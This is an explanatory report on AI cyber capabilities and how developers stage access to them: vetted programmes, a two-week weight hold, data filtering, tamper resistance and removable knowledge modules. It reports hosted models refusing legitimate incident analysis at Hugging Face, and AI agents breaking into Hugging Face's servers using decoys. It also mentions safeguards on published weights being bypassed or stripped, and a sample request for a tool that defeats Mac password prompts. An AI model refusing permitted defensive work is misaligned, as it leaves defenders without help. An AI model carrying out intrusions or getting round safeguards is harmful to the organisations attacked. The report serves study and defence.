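A software developer can often write a patch within days, but users are safe only after they install it. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital may have to test the patch on equipment that patients depend on. Some old machines no longer have a manufacturer to supply patches.

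Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, so open-source projects that publish fixes before shipping them may need to ship much faster, whatever anyone decides about future models.

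Even the fastest medical response takes longer than the usual lag. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, and most of the world's people still hadn't had a first dose by mid-2021. Defenders also can't use a five-month head start to develop a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet.

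Defenders can still use the time to build general protection, such as stocks of masks, systems that detect unusual outbreaks, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Most of these measures take years and depend more on public budgets than on access to a model. A short delay in releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities therefore does little good unless it is part of a longer plan. The reason to hold such a model back is to keep it from attackers for as long as possible. Vetted access also hinders defenders less in biology than in software, because biology has fewer defenders and they are easier to identify.

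None of the cyber estimates covers how long a delay in biology would last, and AISI warned against applying its results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but the test did not measure whether the answers were right.

### The Hugging Face incident from the defenders' side

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, software that uses a language model to sort security warnings detected the attack. The attack consisted of thousands of small automated actions, some of them decoys, and the security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The team first tried hosted models, but according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands, and could not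 distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. The credentials in the log also never left the company's systems. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had blocked it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

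Other defenders have had similar trouble. Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. A safeguard that slows attackers by five months may also slow a defender during the few hours when delay matters most.

The incident is good evidence that a capable open model can help defenders, but it doesn't show that open release helps them on balance. The attacking agents ran on closed models, which according to OpenAI (2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their usual refusals reduced for a test. Keeping GLM-5.2 private would therefore not have prevented the attack, and it would have left the defenders with a weaker model or slower manual work. If criminals had used GLM-5.2 for an attack, its release would have helped both sides.

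Vetted access could have solved the problem too, if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. OpenAI added the company to its vetted cyber programme by 28 July, after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Hugging Face instead advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

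Few defenders have Hugging Face's engineers or hardware. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's claim fits defences that one company can build and distribute to many others, such as a filter on a large email service. Papadatos is right about organisations that have to change their own systems one at a time, and ransomware gangs often attack those organisations.

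### Brockman's "window"

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew a more urgent conclusion from the same incident. He wrote in August 2026, shortly before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, that OpenAI had given its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first and that open models were only a few months behind. He argued that organisations had to find and fix their security flaws before attackers could use those models, and he expected the next open release to make attacks significantly more dangerous.

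As an example, Brockman asked an OpenAI product running GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could buy, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. He also listed steps for companies, including working through known flaws, checking code before it goes into use, and getting approval in advance to use a model that can investigate attacks. He and Hugging Face agree that companies should arrange access to such a model in advance, but they disagree about the supplier. Brockman recommends OpenAI's vetted programme but says competing tools would also do.

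A personal website is an easy case, because its owner can approve every change and nobody suffers if it goes offline for an afternoon. A bank has thousands of connected systems and can't let a model alter them all in an hour. Brockman recognises this and advises companies to keep people in charge of important changes and to start with a single piece of software.

The window is also shorter for some defenders than for others. Companies in Project Glasswing had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. A small organisation that first acted in response to Brockman's post had about two weeks. The typical lag overstates how much time most defenders have, unless somebody with earlier access fixes the software they use. Many organisations run the same operating systems and browsers, so early users can protect many others by fixing that software, but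 this does not correct mistakes in how each organisation has set up its own systems.

Like Zuckerberg, Brockman expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, partly because models may learn to write secure code and to prove mathematically that a program behaves as it should. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this only if the tools are very good.

### An example with 1,000 flaws

Suppose that a closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives it to trusted defenders, who fix 120 flaws a month. An equally capable open model arrives five months later. The numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

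*flaws left = flaws at the start − (flaws fixed per month × months of delay)*

Defenders fix 600 flaws in five months, so 400 remain when attackers get the open model. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| No change | 400 |
| The lag is three months | 640 |
| The lag is seven months | 160 |
| Defenders fix 60 flaws a month | 700 |
| Defenders fix 180 flaws a month | 100 |
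| The software has 500 flaws | 0, after just over four months |
| The software has 2,000 flaws | 1,400 |
| Defenders get access two months late | 640 |
| Programmers add 40 new flaws a month | 600 |

An extra month of delay prevents 120 flaws from reaching attackers, as does raising the rate of repairs from 120 to 144 a month for five months. A government that can't persuade foreign developers to wait might therefore get the same benefit by paying more people to maintain important open-source software. A two-week hold like Z.ai's gives defenders time to fix about 60 flaws, as long as they have the model in the meantime.

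How much harm a delay prevents depends on how the flaws are spread across organisations. Suppose defenders use the delay to fix 600 of 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding and using each flaw that remains. If all the flaws are in one network, the chance of a break-in falls only from over 99.9% to 98%. If 1,000 organisations have one flaw each, the expected number of break-ins falls from ten to four. A delay therefore helps many separate organisations much more than a single badly flawed one, which would be safer replacing its software or disconnecting its network.

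How a delay compares with immediate open release depends on what attackers can already do. Suppose that publishing the model immediately lets more people help, and together they fix 200 flaws a month. They fix all the flaws in five months, but attackers have the model throughout. An average of 500 flaws are open over those five months, so the exposure is 2,500 flaw-months. If trusted defenders get a five-month head start instead, 400 flaws remain at publication. The wider community fixes them in two months, and the exposure is 400 flaw-months. If nobody fixes anything during the delay, the exposure is again 2,500 flaw-months, but it begins five months later.

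Attackers can still use older tools while the new model is unavailable to them. During the five-month head start, an average of 700 flaws are open, or 3,500 flaw-months. If the older tools are a tenth as effective as the new model, they add 350 flaw-months and bring the total to 750, still far below the 2,500 from publishing at once. The two policies do equal harm when the older tools are 60% as effective. Above that level, publishing at once does less harm, because the delay takes little away from attackers and slows repairs.

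For the hardest exploits, the older tools were probably well below 60% in spring 2026. Even in July, Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in about half. A model only slightly better than existing open models would be much closer to the break-even point, so its developer would have a weaker case for waiting.

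## Releasing in stages and vetting users

A head start is useful only if the people who get it can repair things, and if none of them attacks with the model or passes it on. Developers try to arrange this in two ways. A staged release extends a capability in steps, with a check between them. Vetted access admits only people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The two usually go together, in a procedure with five steps:

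1. Choose the first group. For a model that finds software flaws, the best candidates maintain software that many other people run.
2. Check each applicant's identity and purpose. A passport settles the identity, but the purpose takes other evidence, such as a contract to test a client's network.
3. Watch how people use the model, and look for requests that don't fit the purpose they gave.
4. Set what the developer must learn before it admits more people. It should write this down before the first user starts, because afterwards almost any result can look good enough.
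5. Widen access or stop. In its April plan, OpenAI lists several ways to pull back, from smaller quotas and repeated login checks to a lower tier of access or none at all.

A developer can watch use and withdraw access only while it hosts the model, so publishing the weights has to be the last stage.

The choice of the first group also limits what a developer can learn from a stage. Suppose 50 organisations use a model for three months and none misuses it. Even if 6% of such organisations were inclined to misuse it, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no case among 50, so the developer can't confidently rule out a rate that high. A clean record with 3,000 users would rule out anything much above 0.1%, provided the developer notices misuse when it happens. The developer also picked the 50 because it trusted them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public would behave.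 A small first group can still show how many flaws a model finds, how often its safeguards block honest work and how long repairs take.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known staged release was GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. The other three followed over nine months:

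| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The largest version could write plausible articles from a short prompt |
| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a model this good |
| 20 August | 774 million | In a Cornell study, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the *New York Times* |
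| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online and asked how soon others would publish something similar. It also gave researchers at four institutions early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell had readers rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase in size improved credibility much less than the one before. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

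The nine months gave researchers time to study the model, but were a weak test of whether it was safe to publish. People who write spam don't announce their tools, so OpenAI could have missed a good deal of misuse. OpenAI had named the factors it would consider, but did not say what result would have stopped the next release. From late August, it was also withholding something people could get elsewhere, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the largest version. They said anyone could reproduce it for about $50,000 of computing.

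### Structured access

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 ended with weights that anyone could keep. In 2020 the company offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. Toby Shevlane, who had written with Allan Dafoe about publishing research, turned that practice into a general proposal in *Structured Access* (2022). Developers would let people interact with a model without giving them a copy of it.

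Restricting access to a model takes two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may send requests and which ones the model will answer. Controls on modification stop people from altering or copying the model, which would let them escape the controls on use. Together they let a developer set different rules for different uses and change those rules as it learns more. For example, the developer can let a hospital use the model to check its software but block a stranger's request for an attack on the same software.

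Structured access therefore offers more choices than publishing a model or keeping it secret, but it leaves those choices with the developer. It also stops working when people can download a similar model, as happened with GPT-2. In 2026 three developers tried to use the time before that happened to fix software, and they arranged access in quite different ways:

| | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Daybreak (OpenAI) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
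|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 April | 10 August, for the two-tier version | 14 August |
| First users | Organisations Anthropic chose | Individuals and organisations that apply and pass checks | Launch partners Z.ai chose |
| What the public gets | Since June, a related model that blocks risky requests | The ordinary model with its safeguards | The weights |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | Yes | Only before it publishes the weights |
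| Time until GLM-5.3's weights came out | Nearly five months | About two and a half weeks | About two weeks |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic admitted 11 outside launch partners to Project Glasswing, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In April it announced up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for them and $4 million for open-source security groups. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

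In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The results were best where an organisation could fix its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches.

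Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned it separately and sent the flaws to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
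| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month over this period, and maintainers fixed about 100. At that pace, the flaws still open in November would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more. The company's models had found about 38,000 possible flaws in all, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them.

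The true backlog is probably smaller than these numbers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. It also doesn't hear about every repair. Many flaws are also less serious than they first look. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

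Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's records disagreed. Around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as fixed, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. The security expert Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details and, correctly, that almost nothing had been patched. But publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and the software industry usually waits 90 days before doing so. Anthropic partly addresses the complaint about details by publishing a hash for each flaw in the ledger. The hash is a code calculated from the flaw's description, which lets outsiders check later that the description hasn't changed.

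Large companies made real progress on their own products in five months, but open-source projects needed far more time. By the time attackers could first download a possibly comparable model, maintainers had fixed only 421 flaws, even on the higher count. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that the project would give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage, and these figures support that prediction.

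Anthropic may have expected more time. It wrote in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months later. But even with a longer delay, open-source flaws would have been repaired at a rate of only about 100 a month. Anthropic reported in May that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as its model found them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The project's first budget went overwhelmingly to running the model. A further $35 million in credits for securing open-source software came only in August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were released, and credits don't give volunteer maintainers more time.

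It is also unclear how private the flaws were. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer. This is true of flaws that widely available models can find, but less so of those that only a restricted model can find, which are the ones where a head start is useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people could find at least some of the flaws.

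### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme works more like a professional register. Applicants prove their identity, confirm in a legal statement that their work is authorised, secure their accounts and accept monitoring. They can then get one of two tiers of access, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes in detail.

Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters on OpenAI's servers, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further to do specialised security work and refuse less often.

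OpenAI measured how often each would answer advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack or getting round a login check:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference for requests of this kind. It helps with work that the filters had obstructed, such as analysing malicious software or investigating a break-in. An impostor who got into Blue would therefore gain much less than one who got into Red.

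The figures measure how readily each model answers, not how good its answers are. Much of what Red access adds is fewer refusals. On some tests of skill, the specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was no better than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol with Blue access did best on ExploitBench under the standard limits and wrote better reports on the flaws it found, while Cyber did better on another test that involved turning known flaws into attacks.

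That makes the vetting more important. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored in its browser. Of the four versions, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester and a thief could send that request in the same words, and a model that completes 95% of such requests will seldom refuse the thief, so the protection has to come from checking users and monitoring what they do.

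GPT-5.6-Cyber had a head start of only about two and a half weeks after OpenAI announced it before GLM-5.3's weights came out. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was still working with partners to get several sets of flaws fixed, including more than 400 in one operating system's kernel, the core that controls the machine. Fixing all the kernel flaws before the weights came out would have taken more than 20 repairs a day.

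However, it would be unfair to judge OpenAI by that date alone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, it had been vetting defenders since February, and by April a scanning tool it offered had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 was also weaker at building attacks, so Daybreak's users kept an advantage in the hardest work.

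### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first and that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. The company had trained the model on security tasks, but wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's ability in this area "developed faster than we expected". A developer may not know it needs a staged release until the model is nearly finished.

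Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia has worked with Z.ai on a risk framework, so Wagner isn't a neutral source, but a public precedent may still make it easier for other Chinese developers to wait.

The 14-day hold was much too short for repairs. Z.ai and its partners keep a public register of the flaws they have found. On 18 August it listed 2,436, of which they had disclosed 53, according to *GLM-5.3*, an account of the launch. Some of the 2,383 still confidential may already have had patches, but if none did, fixing them all in that time would have meant 170 repairs a day. Open-source maintainers were fixing the flaws Anthropic reported at a rate of about three a day. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so even a maintainer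 who started at once might have finished just as the weights were released, before most users had installed the patch.

Z.ai's stated purpose was to test safeguards, and two weeks was a more reasonable time for that. But Anthropic's staff got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques in most of their simulated tests, so Z.ai either missed those techniques in testing or published the model despite knowing about them. Once the weights were out, anyone could also retrain the model to provide the functions that Z.ai had reserved for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

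In its defence, Z.ai argued that closed programmes leave out the people who most need help, and that advanced tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which it could do on its own servers without publishing the weights. But a team that can't send its code or logs to an outside company needs the weights, as Hugging Face found in July.

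### How vetting goes wrong

Vetting can easily exclude honest people who lack the right papers. Since October, Anthropic has run a programme with three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
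| Red Team Access | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. A new firm can't, and neither can a skilled researcher who works alone, though that researcher might get access from OpenAI, which opens both of its tiers to approved individuals.

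Foreign defenders' access to an American company's programme also depends on American policy. Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier together with the US government. When the government lifted export controls on Mythos 5 this summer, the company restored access for a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio and still have to wait for somebody else to fix it. A developer can detect such exclusion by comparing the organisations it admits with those that apply, by country and size, but this will miss any that never applied because they assumed they would be rejected.

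Both companies now try to reach smaller defenders without vetting each one. In Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't send the model instructions. In OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved security companies use the models on their customers' behalf and keep the access to themselves. This strict form of structured access suits a water utility that wants its software repaired, but not a researcher who wants to try something the product's designers didn't foresee.

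Favouritism is harder to prove. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing and are also partners in OpenAI's programme. They were sensible choices because so many organisations use their products, but they also compete with security companies that had to wait. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Heavy lobbying suggests that applicants don't know the criteria or don't believe the criteria decide who gets access. An outsider could compare a sample of accepted and rejected applications to see whether similar companies got different answers.

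The more accounts a programme has, the more likely it is that at least one will be stolen. If each account has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in any month, the monthly chance of at least one theft is 63% with 1,000 accounts and almost 100% with 10,000. If better login security cuts the risk per account to one in 100,000, those figures drop to 1% and 10%. This is a good reason to require physical security keys, as OpenAI has done for individual Daybreak users since September. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins in its lowest tier from 15 December. The usual signs of theft are a login from a new place, a sudden rise in requests, or work on systems unrelated to the account's owner.

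Monitoring creates a risk of leaks. OpenAI's most trusted users may have to let the company keep records of what they do with the model, and The Next Web pointed out that a thief who got those records would have a guide to unpatched flaws at many organisations. A team that works on classified systems may decline to join because of the records. Details can also leak from maintainers who are handling hundreds of confidential reports. People usually discover such a leak when someone attacks a flaw before its details are public, though the attacker may have found the flaw independently.

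Finally, a stage of restricted access may never end. Anthropic wrote in May that it would make models of Mythos Preview's class generally available once it had much stronger safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which passes many risky requests to a weaker model. The public got most of the general ability after two months, but Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2, the third successor to Mythos Preview, to vetted users.

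Permanently limiting access to vetted users may be the right policy, since a tool that writes attacks on request may never be suitable for everyone. But the developer should then describe the policy as a permanent licence rather than a stage of release. A restriction looks permanent when the developer can't name a result that would end it, or names only "stronger safeguards" without giving a test for them.

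### Gatekeeping and objective checks

Critics object more to two companies now deciding which defenders get the best tools than to any single mistake. Access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. Axios noted that selective access lets the companies restrict dangerous abilities while making money from them. The companies can also take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can only reapply to the same company, after waiting seven days.

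OpenAI replies that a developer can avoid favouritism by checking everyone against the same objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and can then admit far more people than a committee could choose by hand. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 50 intend harm, and the checks stop 90% of those 50 but also reject 5% of the honest applicants. The programme then admits about 9,450 defenders and five attackers, and turns away about 500 honest people. Stricter checks that stop 98% of the attackers but reject 20% of honest applicants would let in one attacker and turn away about 2,000 honest people. Hand-picking 50 organisations might admit no attackers but would leave nearly everyone else without the tool. For something like Daybreak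 Blue, which adds little to an attacker's abilities, the looser checks look clearly better. For Red, five attackers could do a great deal of damage before anyone noticed, so it may be worth turning away more honest people to keep attackers out.

OpenAI followed this pattern. In April its most permissive tier was by invitation only, so the promise of objective access applied mainly to the lower tiers. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach, with published requirements and a two-day target for its lowest tier, but it still does detailed reviews for its highest.

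Objective criteria make decisions more predictable, but the company still writes them. Even a rule that applies equally to everyone can favour established firms, as a requirement for certificates does. Objective criteria also can't settle every case, because documents can't prove what an applicant will do later. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run such projects. That body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, and it would have less reason than the companies to favour the companies' own customers.

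## Reducing the risk of open weights before release

Vetting, filters and account closures depend on the developer's own servers, so they don't work on a model that anyone can download. Before publishing a model, though, a developer can reduce its dangerous knowledge or make it harder to alter. The developer can also choose which model to publish, when, and to whom.

### Leaving dangerous material out

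A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes a huge amount of general text. Later training can teach it to avoid a subject but usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. The surest way to keep that knowledge out is therefore to remove the relevant documents before pretraining starts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They built a filter with two steps:

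1. A language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and a simple search looked for those terms in every training document. More than 90% of documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, judged whether each remaining document should go.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training did. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the text and others on filtered text. For the strictest filtering, it skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

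The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure models' knowledge of dual-use biology, a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Models can often guess the answers to such questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the choices. In that format, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Filtering did not reduce their abilities outside biology.

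The filtered models were also harder to teach the missing subject. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text quickly weakened those added protections but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. This matters because honest users often adapt a model to their own work and could remove a safeguard by accident.

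Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second kind of protection helped, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. They point out that someone who can find a dangerous passage could also read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need the passage explained, and multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model explains things.

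The team also tried teaching the models false facts about biological threats. This often raised their test scores, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with the subject.

Filtering has had mixed results in other models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of experimental Anthropic models. This cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved their useful abilities. But filtering did little in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which suggests that the details of the filter matter a lot. Developers seldom publish those details. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*,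 and nobody has shown publicly that filtering works as well at that size.

Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open models, along with audits in which outsiders have full access to the weights. The institute describes these ratings as best guesses, and it helped run the *Deep Ignorance* study.

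### Training a model to resist modification

Filtering training data can't help a model that has already been trained. For such models, researchers have tried to make the safeguards survive later changes, and several methods appeared in 2024. One approach is to simulate an attacker's changes during further training, check whether the safeguards still work, and adjust the weights to make the safeguards more resistant.

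Early results looked strong because developers mostly chose the tests for their own methods. Papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers found that the best methods lasted only several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open models, including five versions with published defences, and none kept its safeguards. Some methods also have side effects. Earlier tests cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the best-known methods made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

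In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue that it is far too early to dismiss these methods and that developers should invest more in them. They also note that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model versions that people have deliberately stripped of safeguards. A model's refusals can still prevent accidents and deter casual misuse, but for now a developer shouldn't rely on them when deciding whether to publish the weights.

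Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed that rule before it released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions that comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. These versions were no more dangerous than open models people could already download, so the decision to publish didn't depend on the safeguards lasting. This kind of test becomes more important as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between their dangerous abilities with and without safeguards.

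### Modules that can be held back

A filtered model is ignorant for everyone, including a laboratory that needs advanced virology to develop a vaccine. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a cheaper alternative at the research company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. They call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and it works like this:

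1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and a few dual-use subjects.
2. It adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each of those subjects.
3. When the model trains on virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore builds up in the module.
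4. After training, the developer can delete the module, and the knowledge in it goes too.

A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users.

In the most realistic experiment, the team trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. One training run replaced five, and could in principle replace 16, since each of the four modules can be on or off.

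Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the text. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through its training. When the team removed the labels from half the training text, as might happen in practice, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to forget, while filtering scored 0.85. Filtering did worse because it left unlabelled virology text in the training data, whereas GRAM's virology module seems to have absorbed much of that text.

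But a score of 0.60 doesn't measure how much help the model could give someone. Predicting the text of a virology paper depends partly on ordinary grammar, which every model learns. The scores on removed subjects fell as the team increased the model's size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging. However, each score is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that in absolute terms the bigger models were better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

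In the main experiment, GRAM did about as well as a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then gives it a small add-on for each dual-use subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once or when labels were missing. A developer that wants only one public version and one private version may not need GRAM.

In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, mentioned this research as a promising way to make open weights safer. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The developer would also have to guard the withheld module as carefully as a closed model, because a leak would undo much of the benefit of holding it back.

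### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

Much of biology consists of specific findings, such as the conditions a procedure needs and the results of past attempts. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning, so a developer may be able to leave them out of the training data without affecting ordinary use. The company says it is an open question whether a more capable model could still work out some of what is missing.

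The same idea could explain why filtering does little to stop toxic language, which doesn't require precise knowledge from a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

Even in biology, a developer may have to remove a lot of training data. According to *Open Technical Problems*, filtering seems to last when it covers a whole scientific field but not when it covers a narrow topic. Honest researchers lose more as the filter gets broader. Holding back a module would reduce that loss, because vetted researchers could still use the complete model.

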